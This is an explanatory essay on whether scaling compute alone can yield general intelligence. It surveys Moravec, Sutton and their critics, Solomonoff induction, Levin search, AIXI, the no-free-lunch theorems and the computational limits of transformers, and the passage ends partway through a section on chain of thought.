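# Whether adding compute to neural networks will by itself produce general intelligence

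## What the claim says and what the sceptic denies

The scaling hypothesis is the view that neural networks will become generally intelligent if they grow large enough and train on enough data with enough compute. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform any intellectual task a person can, at human level or above. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but it gained a wide following after 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with abilities that nobody had specifically trained into it. Sceptics reply that learning means finding one program among astronomically many, that computation alone cannot find it, and that past successes owe much to whatever narrowed the search.

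### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Text, an image or a board position enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (replacing negative values with zero, for instance) and passes the results on. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

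Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are noise. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes a loop in which the model makes a prediction, a loss function scores the error, and a learning algorithm updates the weights. Engineers then test the model on examples kept out of training to check whether it has merely memorised the training data.

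For text, the usual loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 3 bits when *p* is 1/8. Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting each weight *w*. It calculates the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss *L* changes as *w* increases, and replaces *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the weights and takes a few times as much computation as making the prediction.

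Pretraining applies this loop to huge collections of existing text. Nobody has to label the text, because each next word serves as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards usually comes afterwards. The model writes many attempts at, say, a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. This lets a model get better at methods that are rare in its training text, but only if some attempts pass.

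A network performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, which may be too little for a problem with many steps. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input, which gives it more rounds of computation. Compute used on a problem after training is called test-time compute. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists repeated sampling and tree search as other ways to use it. A smaller model that works longer can sometimes match a larger one that answers immediately.

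### From Moravec to GPT-3

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and full case for compute as a Stanford student, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He pointed out that evolution had produced intelligent animals along several separate lines, including octopuses, birds and mammals, so intelligence was perhaps easier to construct than his colleagues assumed. He thought they lacked computing power. He estimated that the human visual system performs ten billion simple operations on image points every second. A PDP-10, which he used for comparison, needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, making it 1.6 million times too slow. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and that most AI problems already had brute-force solutions that no existing machine could practically run.

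Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed within the month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) called the statement about brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted. He thought existing computers would be enough if someone programmed them well. (Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembers McCarthy joking that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.) But McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

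Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) turned the comparison into a forecast. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec extended the historical fall in the price of computing and expected $1,000 machines of that power in the 2020s. He attributed AI's slow start to the computers available to AI programs, which stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Once their power began to double yearly, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive.

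The estimate is rough. Moravec later said it rose from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s, partly because he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume. It also covers only the compute needed to run a very efficient program that does the brain's work, not the compute needed to find that program. In his exchange with Hanson about the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec wrote that intuitive intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as processing power.

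In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a rule for researchers from the same trend. He looked back over 70 years of AI and found a recurring sequence. Researchers build their own knowledge of a domain into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses far more computation. Deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and search combined with self-play mastered Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models displaced programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, the methods that can use more of it do better over any period somewhat longer than a research project. Search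 and learning are the two methods that seem able to use more computation without limit.

This claim is about which research strategy works. It is weaker than the claim that compute is enough, because someone still has to invent the method. CeSIA distinguishes engineering that encodes knowledge of one domain, which Sutton warns against, from engineering that makes better use of compute in general. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is an example of the second kind.

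The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even this omits much of the human labour, because human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. In *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton a week later, he notes that people design the convolutional networks used for images to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Learning this from scratch would take many times more computation. He also cites a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. A vast labelled training set might fix that, but people would then be supplying their knowledge through the labels.

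Later experience has favoured Sutton on network design. An essay reposted by the blog New Savanna (2026) describes months of work at an Oxford vision laboratory on hand-crafted inductive biases (a learner's built-in preferences among explanations that fit the data equally well). In early 2021, a simpler system with far more pretraining compute outperformed them all. Brooks's point about data is harder to dismiss, because the winning systems also trained on more data.

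The argument took its modern form with GPT-3. The model was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the model, Gwern Branwen (2020) took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

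Branwen argues that predicting text should lead to reasoning because a model eventually needs reasoning to reduce its error further. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, vocabulary and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gap between a good model and a person comes from rare, hard cases, such as remembering that a character has died or that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Matching pronouns to names might reduce the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this argument, a model that closes the gap must have acquired the logic and knowledge behind the text. Memorising would not be enough, because although a network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take,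 the internet contains too many to store. Eventually the simplest component that predicts them all is one that adds.

Branwen admits that this argument long struck him as a magic trick. It shows that a low enough error would require intelligence, but not that training can reach that error. The text might run out, the models might need to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or the network might keep learning surface facts forever. Other algorithms can solve every problem in theory but need "computers bigger than the universe". He was persuaded when GPT-3 worked and its error matched the trend from smaller models. Even so, he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where the new abilities would appear.

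### The weak claim, the strong claim and the charge of unfalsifiability

The weak scaling claim is that a network's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. The strong claim is that continued growth of compute and data is enough to produce general intelligence without new ideas. Authors use the labels differently. Branwen uses "weak" for the view, which he ascribes to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, using compute to help find them. CeSIA uses it for the view that scale drives most progress but needs targeted improvements.

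The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak claim from a strong one and argue that only the weak one is falsifiable. The weak claim is that loss follows a power law, *L* = *aC*ᵏ, where *C* is compute and *k* is a negative constant (between −0.07 and −0.35 in early measurements across several kinds of task). It would be false if the curve flattened. They also find this claim uninteresting alone, since a lower loss matters only if abilities come with it. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. No result could count against it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

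They add two worries about measurement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in 2023 that sudden jumps in GPT models' arithmetic performance disappeared when the scoring gave credit for nearly correct answers. A test built for people may also measure something different in a machine. Scores on IQ tests are meaningful in humans because they correlate with one another in ways that language models' scores do not.

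The charge depends on the word "unexpectedly", which is not part of the strong claim as defined above. "Enough, without new ideas" does exclude some outcomes, such as a loss that keeps falling for years while the network still lacks an ordinary human ability. But a defender can answer any such failure by saying that the network needs more compute, and if a success involved a new technique, people can dispute whether the technique was a new idea. To make the strong claim testable, someone has to specify how much compute it allows and what else the network may have.

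### The sceptic's argument

McCarthy and Brooks each held a piece of a more general objection. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Learning a skill means finding a program that performs it. (A trained network counts as a program, since its weights fix its output for every input.)
2. The number of possible programs doubles with every bit of length.
3. No feasible amount of compute can search that many programs blindly.
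4. A search that succeeds therefore owes its success to guidance, meaning anything that makes some programs come up for trial before others.
5. Compute alone does not supply guidance.

The conclusion is that adding compute will not by itself produce general intelligence.

Simple arithmetic shows how few programs blind search could test. Branwen gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Even on the very generous assumption that testing a program took a single operation, this budget would only cover every program of up to 77 bits, the length of fewer than ten characters of text. A thousand times more compute would add ten bits. By comparison, if each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights could take only two values, the network would have 2 to the power of 175 billion possible settings, though many would be equivalent.

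Hardly anyone defends blind search, so the dispute is about the premise that compute alone supplies no guidance. There are at least two ways to challenge that premise. One is that even a little very general guidance may greatly shorten the search. Moravec pointed out in 1976 that finding the best assembly of parts usually takes effort exponential in the number of parts, but that a designer who builds in stages faces this exponential growth only within each stage. A 100-bit design could take 2¹⁰⁰ trials, about 10³⁰, if searched all at once. In ten stages of ten bits it takes about 10,000, provided that there is some way to judge each partial design.

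Compute may also improve the guidance. Branwen suggests that a big network contains a vast number of smaller ones, and that those that overfit the data average out, leaving a preference for simple solutions. If he is right, a larger network changes which programs training reaches first. The sceptic can still point out that the tests for the stages and the preference for simplicity come partly from a network design that people found by trial and error.

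### Five sources of guidance

In current systems the guidance comes from five places.

- The design of the network makes some programs easy to express and others awkward. Brooks's convolutional networks are the standard example.
- Gradients replace the trial of whole programs with small downhill steps, and a single pass gives a direction for every weight.
- Human-made data carries the results of thinking that people have already done. Branwen compares humanity to cyanobacteria, constantly giving off text that relies on logic, causality and history.
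- Automatic checkers, such as the rules of Go or the tests for a piece of code, separate good attempts from bad ones cheaply. They exist only where a machine can decide correctness, and somebody has to write them.
- Human steering covers the choices that people go on making: the training regime, the mix of data and tasks, the runs to abandon, and the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts.

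The meaning of the strong claim depends on how many of these "by itself" allows. If it allows none, the claim is that blind search works, which is false. If it allows a general-purpose network and gradients, the claim becomes a bold thesis about learning from raw experience, close to Sutton's hope for agents that "can discover like we can". Branwen's version also allows human text and assumes that researchers already have an architecture that scales. Adding automatic checkers brings the claim close to a description of how laboratories train their models in 2026. If unlimited human steering is allowed too, the claim is little more than that researchers with more computers will eventually build general intelligence, which many sceptics could accept.

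### Three questions

People who argue about scaling are often answering different questions. One is whether scaling would produce general intelligence with unlimited compute. That standard is very low because it allows methods nobody can build. A table that stored every text anyone might write would predict text well, and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every program consistent with the data and favours short ones, needs little except endless computation.

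Whether scaling works with attainable compute is a separate question. The answer depends on how fast error falls with each extra unit of compute, how much text exists, and how much anyone can pay. McCarthy's doubt about a billion-fold increase concerned this question.

If scaling did succeed, it would still be hard to settle whether compute was the cause. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess, illustrates the difficulty. Sutton counts it as a victory for computation. Moravec credits the rise of computer chess especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and well-adjusted position scores, which grandmasters helped to tune for Deep Blue. The two accounts are compatible, because compute grew the most but machines also needed a way to score positions to make use of the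 extra search.

The history of neural networks does not separate the effect of compute from that of data, because the two grew together. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that the basic algorithms existed in the 1980s and became effective in the 2010s, when researchers had bigger datasets and graphics processors to run them on. CeSIA cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms account for 35% of the performance gains in language models and scale for the other 65%. But scale in that estimate means compute and data combined, so the 65% includes some of the guidance that people supplied by writing the text.

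## Universal learners in theory and what they cost

A universal learner is a method that, given enough data and compute, learns any pattern a computer program could generate. Theorists have known of such methods since the 1960s. They need almost no knowledge of the world and very little data, but far more compute than anyone could supply.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The theory starts from a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of a million ones, which takes three words to describe, with the record of a million coin tosses, which probably takes about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant, because a program written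 for one language can run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the data.

Most strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute *K* for every string. Finding a program that prints a string gives an upper limit on its *K*, but a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to determine whether it will eventually print the string.

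Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction in 1964. His prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that a computer that can run any program, given random coin flips as its program, produces output beginning with *x*. The chance of the flips spelling out a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so *M*(*x*) is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs whose output begins with *x*. After the data *x*, the probability that a 1 comes next is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*). Programs that contradict the data are excluded, and the rest keep their weights. If only two programs remained, a 10-bit one predicting 1 and a 13-bit one predicting 0, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of 1.

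*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on the error of Solomonoff induction when a computable process μ generates the data. The expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over infinitely many predictions, is at most *K*(μ) ln 2, where *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If the process has no randomness and that program has *N* bits, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than *N* mistakes and then predicts perfectly.

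The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, and the learner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after *m* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program is never removed and has a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so the learner can make at most *N* mistakes.

The learner therefore makes at most 100 mistakes on a 100-bit rule, even though about 10³⁰ other rules have the same length. But the bound doesn't cover computation, which is infinite because there are infinitely many programs and some of them loop forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version of the prior that limits programs to *L* bits, *s* steps and a fixed length of output. It approaches the true prior as the limits rise, but computing it exactly by running every program takes up to about 2ᴸ⁺¹ × *s* steps, and nobody can calculate how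 much of the true prior is still missing.

An approximation also weakens the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose total log loss on data drawn from the prior is within η bits of the ideal. In an environment of complexity *K*, such a predictor's summed squared error can be on the order of *K* + η2ᴷ, and for infinitely many environments some predictor within the η-bit allowance has an error that large. To construct one, they take an opening sequence that the prior makes very unlikely and have the predictor guess blindly for a long time after it. This hardly affects the average loss, but in the environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor always makes those bad guesses. With *K* = 100 and η a millionth of a bit, the second term is about 10²⁴.

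The extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weight. So a nearly ideal predictor can do very well on average and still fail on a rare task. Li and Teng conclude that there is a case for collecting or generating extra training data for important tasks that are rare in the existing data. That would be a form of guidance, since somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

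### Levin search

Solomonoff induction averages over every program that fits. It is a more modest aim to find one program that solves a given problem, and in 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal way to do so for problems whose answers a machine can check. Marcus Hutter's short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms, either of which might be the faster. Running both at half speed gives an answer in twice the time of the faster one. Levin search does this with all programs at once, and a program of *n* bits gets a 2⁻ⁿ share of the time. In a version that Hutter describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search proceeds in phases:

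1. Start with phase *i* = 1.
2. Run every program shorter than *i* bits for 2ⁱ × 2⁻ⁿ steps, where *n* is its length. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets four.
3. Check whatever the programs have produced, and stop if an answer is correct.
4. Otherwise, go on to phase *i* + 1.

Suppose a program of *n* bits can solve the problem and pass the check in *t* steps. It gets enough time in the first phase *i* where 2ⁱ is at least 2ⁿ × *t*. Each phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps, because the shares add up to no more than 1. All the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the last one, so the whole search takes 2ⁿ × *t* steps, to within a small factor. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the multiplier as 2ⁿ⁺¹ and attributes the method's limited practical use to it.

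Levin search counts as optimal in the theory of algorithms because the multiplier does not depend on the size of the problem, so as problems grow, its running time grows no faster than that of the best program. Hutter later found an algorithm that avoids the exponential multiplier and needs no answer checker, because it searches through proofs about what programs do and how long they take. But it has a fixed start-up time that is even larger.

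Levin search also gives a way to measure guidance in bits. In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber replaces the 2⁻ⁿ share with any initial bias *P*, which could come from program length or from a grammar that makes some constructions more likely than others. The search then takes about *t*/*P*(*p*) steps to find program *p*. Each doubling of *P*(*p*) halves the search time, so each doubling can reasonably be counted as one bit of guidance.

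### AIXI

An intelligent agent also has to act, and AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. At each step it considers every program that could be generating its surroundings and that fits its history so far, again weighting a program of n bits by 2⁻ⁿ. It calculates the expected total reward of each possible course of action up to some horizon, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step, and takes the first action of the best course. Lattimore and Hutter describe AIXI as an apparently universal solution for reinforcement learning, as Solomonoff induction is for prediction.

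AIXI is incomputable for the same reasons. Its time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per decision. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward it will obtain. Then, at every decision, it runs all the programs that have such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps per decision, on top of the search for proofs. If *l* is 100 and *t* is a million, that's about 10³⁶ steps per decision.

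### The arithmetic of program space

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, programs of 100 bits. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about 40,000 years to test them all, or half that on average to find a particular one. Each additional bit doubles the time.

| Bits left to search | Time at 10¹⁸ tests a second |
|---|---|
| 40 | about a millionth of a second |
| 60 | about a second |
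| 80 | two weeks |
| 100 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 42 billion years |

Now suppose guidance supplies 60 of the 100 bits, perhaps because someone has already written that part of the program or the programming language has a built-in command for it. Only 2⁴⁰ candidates remain, about 1.1 trillion. The same machine tests them in a microsecond, and a machine a trillion times slower takes 13 days.

Replacing this guidance takes a very large increase in compute. The billion-fold increase that McCarthy thought might not be enough is equivalent to only 30 bits of guidance. To match 60 bits, the machine would have to be 10¹⁸ times faster.

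But guidance cannot favour every program, because the shares of search time add up to at most 1. No more than 2⁴⁰ programs can each have a share of 2⁻⁴⁰, so a bias worth 60 bits can help at most one 100-bit program in 10¹⁸. If the right program is not among those it favours, the search may well take longer than without the bias.

The programs that matter for general intelligence are probably much longer. In 1950 Alan Turing guessed how large a program would have to be to pass his conversation test, and *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (Hoang and Guerraoui, 2018) translates his guess into modern terms as about a billion bits. The figure is very rough, because Turing based it on the number of synapses he thought language used. A century of blind search at 10¹⁸ tests a second covers programs of about 91 bits, so on Turing's figure the rest of the billion bits would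 have to come from a source other than blind search.

Solomonoff's bound implies that data can single out even a billion-bit program, but a blind search uses data only to reject finished programs, and a failed program gives no hint about which one to try next. Data can shorten the search only if partial success points towards better candidates, as it does in Moravec's design by stages or in gradient descent. Whether there are enough such hints depends on the problem and on how the learner represents programs, so it can't be determined by counting programs.

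### The no-free-lunch theorems

If every bias towards some programs is a bias against others, perhaps no bias is better than any other overall. David Wolpert and William Macready proved precise statements of this kind in their no-free-lunch theorems, which sceptics often cite against general-purpose learning.

The theorem for search is in Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A problem is a function *f* that gives each point of a finite space one of finitely many cost values. A search algorithm picks a new point on the basis of the points it has already visited and their costs. Let *d* be the sequence of costs it has seen after *m* distinct points. Then for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

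Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over all possible functions *f*. Any measure of performance based on *d* therefore has the same average for both. Hill climbing does no better than random search, or than going downhill when the aim is to go up. The theorem counts the points visited and ignores how much computation the algorithm uses to choose them.

Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) had already treated learning from labelled examples, measuring error on inputs outside the training set. In the version that Lattimore and Hutter state, every algorithm has an expected error of (*k* − 1)/*k* on unseen inputs, where *k* is the number of labels, which is exactly chance. A small case shows why. With three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. After a learner has seen two of the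 labels, two functions still fit, one that labels the third input 0 and one that labels it 1, so any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other.

This holds even for perverse methods. Cross-validation tests learning algorithms on data held back from their training and picks the one that does best. Wolpert considers "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst, and finds that it does better than cross-validation on "as many" problems as it does worse.

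All this assumes that every problem is equally likely. In effect, a separate coin toss decides each label, so the labels in the training set carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter remark that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue. For search, a weaker assumption is enough. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, describe a theorem that all algorithms perform equally well, averaged uniformly over a set of functions, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the inputs of any function in it gives another function in the set. A set of smooth functions fails this condition, because shuffling the inputs of a smooth function makes it jagged.

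Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving things about other distributions. He never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed. He also points out that showing they are not is not enough to choose an algorithm, because the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. The algorithm has to match the particular structure of real problems.

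### Compressible data as the reply

Whether real problems share a structure is therefore a question of fact. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, and that the structure is low Kolmogorov complexity. They first prove their own no-free-lunch theorem to show why learning is impossible in the uniform case. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier predicts them much better than chance unless its description is about as long as the information it saves. This means a classifier can do well on random data only by storing the answers.

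They then tested whether real labels are like this. If a trained network gives the correct label probability *p*, that label can be encoded in about −log₂ *p* bits. The total for all the labels, plus the size of the compressed network, is an upper limit on the labels' complexity. They compressed the labels of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below the size of a direct listing. Uniformly random labels can almost never be compressed that much.

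Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Convolutional networks have a built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which doesn't help here because the order of the columns is arbitrary. The networks still did well on unseen rows. Most of their accuracy followed from a mathematical bound that depends only on their training error, the amount of data and how far the trained networks compress. This is fairly good evidence that the networks' preference for simplicity carries over to areas their designers never had in mind.

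They also dispute that people must choose a different learner for each amount of data. They combined a small vision network, which does better on small datasets, with a large network, which does better on large ones, and added a penalty for relying on the large network. The combination did well on both small and large datasets.

Wolpert already answered arguments of this type in a 2020 paper. He says that earlier work using algorithmic information theory against his theorems simply assumes a prior that favours short programs and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorems allow. This is logically correct, but Goldblum and colleagues have measured real datasets, so they have some evidence for their prior. That evidence is biased, since people mostly collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. Concluding that future problems will also be compressible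 also relies on the inductive step that Hume questioned. But few sceptics of scaling would want to rely on Hume's objection, because it applies equally to human learning.

A learner that prefers simple rules can still go wrong with poor data. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a free lunch exists under Solomonoff's prior, but they call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm does well without good training data. In their example, the data are the sixteen 4-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and each string's label is its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses choose the training strings, the learner will probably find the right rule. A universal learner therefore still depends on being given a broad enough sample.

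### How much guidance a simplicity preference provides

One general preference can serve many domains if their data is compressible, and much real data is, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't show that each domain needs its own specially designed learner. This preference takes very little information to specify and contains nothing specific to vision, language or chess, so it seems fair to still call a learner that has it universal.

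But this helps the scaling argument less than it may seem to. A preference for simplicity determines which of the programs that fit the data a learner should believe, but not how to find them. Levin search already tries short programs first, and it still takes about 2ⁿ × *t* steps. If a badly chosen programming language makes the right program 100 bits longer, Solomonoff induction makes at most 100 more mistakes, but Levin search takes about 10³⁰ times as long.

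"Compressible" is also a relative term. A trillion bits of data that a billion-bit program could reproduce would be extremely compressible, but nobody could find that program by testing candidates one by one. So the findings of Goldblum and colleagues can be consistent with Hoang and Guerraoui's conjecture that most real-world problems have a complexity above a billion bits. Some short programs even produce output that looks random to every feasible method, and modern encryption relies on them.

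The same arithmetic gives some idea of how much human guidance goes into network design. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 validation examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new data would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. Choosing among 100 million models supplies only about 27 bits of information. They also cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits into 280 characters, which is at most 2,240 bits. That is almost nothing next to Turing's billion bits, so the sceptic can't plausibly say that human designers wrote most of the final program into the network. But 2,240 bits is far more than the 91 bits that a century of blind search could cover, and the code is this short only because it calls on a large software library that people wrote earlier.

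The premise that compute alone supplies no guidance therefore holds for methods that enumerate programs, whether or not they favor short ones. To be an exception, a learner has to use the data to decide what to try next, and do so well across many domains without new human help for each. Gradient descent on a large network is the main candidate. Researchers disagree about how closely the trained network resembles Solomonoff's ideal. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gives exponentially higher probability to simpler number sequences. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim tested 26 language-model checkpoints and found no sign that greater scale brought them closer to the ideal (*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, 2026).

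## What neural networks can represent and learn in principle

The claim that a large network can learn any program combines three claims. The first is that some setting of the weights computes the program, since gradient descent can only find programs the network can express. The second is that training reaches that setting, or an equally good one, from wherever it starts. The third is that a realistic amount of data is enough to tell the program apart from others.

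Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, treat what a network can express, how many examples it needs, and how it is trained as separate sources of error, and regard the first two as under control in theory. A network of polynomial size can express any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with its size. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³. Theorists count it as feasible, and exponential growth such as 2ⁿ as infeasible. Training is the difficulty, because finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard, which means that probably no method does it quickly in every case.

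Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives a small example of a function that a network can represent but may fail to learn. A network in which every input connects to every output has to copy a binary number. It can do this if each output has a weight of 1 from its matching input and 0 from the others. But if every number in the training set is odd, the last bit is always 1, and the last output can reach zero error by always giving 1. The network then gets even numbers wrong. More compute wouldn't help, because the training error is already zero.

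### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem about neural networks covers only what they can represent. In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. The case of a single input shows why. A neuron with large weights acts as a step, two steps make a bump, and a row of bumps of the right heights approximates any continuous curve.

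The universal approximation theorem gives no useful upper limit on how wide the network may need to be. Ten bumps can roughly outline a curve with one input, but a grid with ten cells along each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights or guarantee that the network will be accurate on inputs missing from the data.

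Skalse points out that lookup tables and decision trees could also predict text to any desired accuracy, given enough data and storage. Universal approximation is therefore no reason to expect more from a neural network than from a lookup table.

Abbe and Sandon cite a less famous but more informative result, a proof that if a program computes a yes/no function in *T* steps, a network whose size is of the order of *T*² can compute it too. For a million-step program, a network of about 10¹² units is enough, up to a constant factor. That size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each one. But a network that imitates a program step by step generally needs about as many layers as the program has steps, and the networks behind language models have a fixed number of layers.

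### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has the same number of layers, perhaps a hundred, however long its input is. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, which makes training fast on graphics processors. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that this design limits what a transformer can compute. If the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰.

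TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. These problems include addition, multiplication and sorting. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives the limit in an equivalent logical form, first-order logic with an added quantifier for "most".

Tracking a ball under five shuffled cups seems to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose the ball starts under the first cup, and the cups in positions 1 and 3 are swapped, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. Anyone can follow a list of swaps one at a time, but no transformer of fixed depth can give the right answer in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it. With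 four or fewer cups, a mathematical shortcut puts the problem in TC⁰.

The limit is less serious for this game because neighbouring swaps can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A network with 100 layers is deep enough for that. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for tracking problems of this kind. The limit is more serious for tasks with no known parallel shortcut, such as running an arbitrary program. For these tasks, the required depth grows with the length of the computation, and making the network wider without adding layers doesn't help.

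### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

A chain of thought provides the missing depth. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. To work out each new position, it only has to read the previous one and look up the next swap, which a shallow network can do.

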